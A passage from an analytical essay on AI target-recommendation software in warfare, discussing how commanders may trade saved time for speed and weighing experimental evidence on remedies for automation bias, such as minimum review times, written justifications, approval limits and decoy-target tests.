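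The argument is plausible. Suppose that a target takes 100 minutes, 97 to gather the data and three to think. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, an officer can think for ten minutes and finish in 17. He then thinks more than three times as long about each target and deals with nearly six times as many in the same time. Maven can also detect what people miss. Manson told Hendrix about an algorithm in Somalia that spotted a person hiding in the bushes before any human did, and it could presumably spot a hidden child too.

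An army could instead keep the three minutes of thinking and finish a target every ten minutes. Commanders decide how to use the time the software saves. Klare quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Iran campaign, saying that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He evidently wants both, but a commander under attack will usually feel more pressure for speed than for better judgement.

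Armies can also use the saving to reduce staff. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps's cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If Cukor's percentages applied to the older cell, its members did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people couldn't equal that even if software did all their clerical work. They may think better because they see all the evidence in one place, but people probably spend less time in total thinking about the targets than they did in 2003.

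A faster process can leave time for slow decisions where they matter most. In an exercise described in the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the corps showed that it could complete its special review of sensitive targets within two hours. Spending two hours on a target near a mosque and 45 seconds on a tank in the desert might be sensible, provided somebody knows which targets are sensitive. If a map wrongly shows a school as part of a military base, the school could miss the slower review that should catch the error.

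### Ways to protect the decision

A minimum review time is the simplest remedy, and experiments offer some indirect support for it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people plan healthy meals with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some got it only on request. These participants relied less on bad advice than people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, but they liked these arrangements less.

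In that experiment the delay came before the advice, when people still had to think for themselves. Locking the button for two minutes after the machine has named a target might do much less, because the officer can spend that time on something else. Making people decide first doesn't fully solve the problem either. Holbrook and colleagues had every volunteer do that, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

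Occasionally working without the machine may not restore an officer's independence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute report experiments in which people sorted images with help from an AI that made one particular kind of mistake. When the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it kept making the same mistake and extended it to ambiguous images. A colleague who had never seen the machine's proposals might be a better check.

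Armies could require an officer to write down why he approved each target. The closest test is an experiment from 2000, in which Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with an unreliable automated aid. Students who expected to account for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias, but they didn't have to write a reason for every action. Tossell and colleagues did collect written reasons from their cadets, but they had no comparison group that gave none, so they couldn't determine whether writing improved anyone's judgement.

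The cadets' explanations also suggest a weakness in this remedy. About half of them changed their answers after the first advice, but very few wrote that they were just following the adviser. They gave reasons about saving lives or protecting innocent people. Those reasons may have been sincere, but they would not have shown an inspector how much the advice had mattered. An officer with forty vehicles to approve could also paste the same sentence forty times. It would be better to ask him what he would expect to see if the truck were civilian, because he would have to look at the picture to answer.

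That question prompts him to consider contrary evidence, which the software could also display. In 1984 the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues found that asking people to consider the opposite result corrected their bias in judging evidence, while telling them to be fair did little. The cadets' second change of mind also shows that opposing advice can influence people who have just accepted a recommendation, though they may simply have followed whatever they heard last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together instead of one after another, but they didn't test this. Targeting software made to show contrary evidence every time might often show something trivial, and officers might learn to ignore such evidence.

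No published experiment seems to have tested a limit on how many targets an officer may approve in a shift. At 45 seconds each, he could approve 640 in eight hours. A limit of 48 would allow him ten minutes for each, but he could still approve all 48 in the first hour. The army could also add officers, which would be expensive, but targets would still get careful review if the new officers did the work properly. A limit would mainly prevent commanders from demanding a pace that makes careful review impossible.

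None of the tests of these remedies involved trained officers approving real targets, and an army could run better tests itself. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, an army could put pictures of tractors and school buses among the proposed targets and try the remedies on different groups of officers. If one group approved nine out of ten tractors, commanders would know the officers weren't checking, even if they had written down their reasons.
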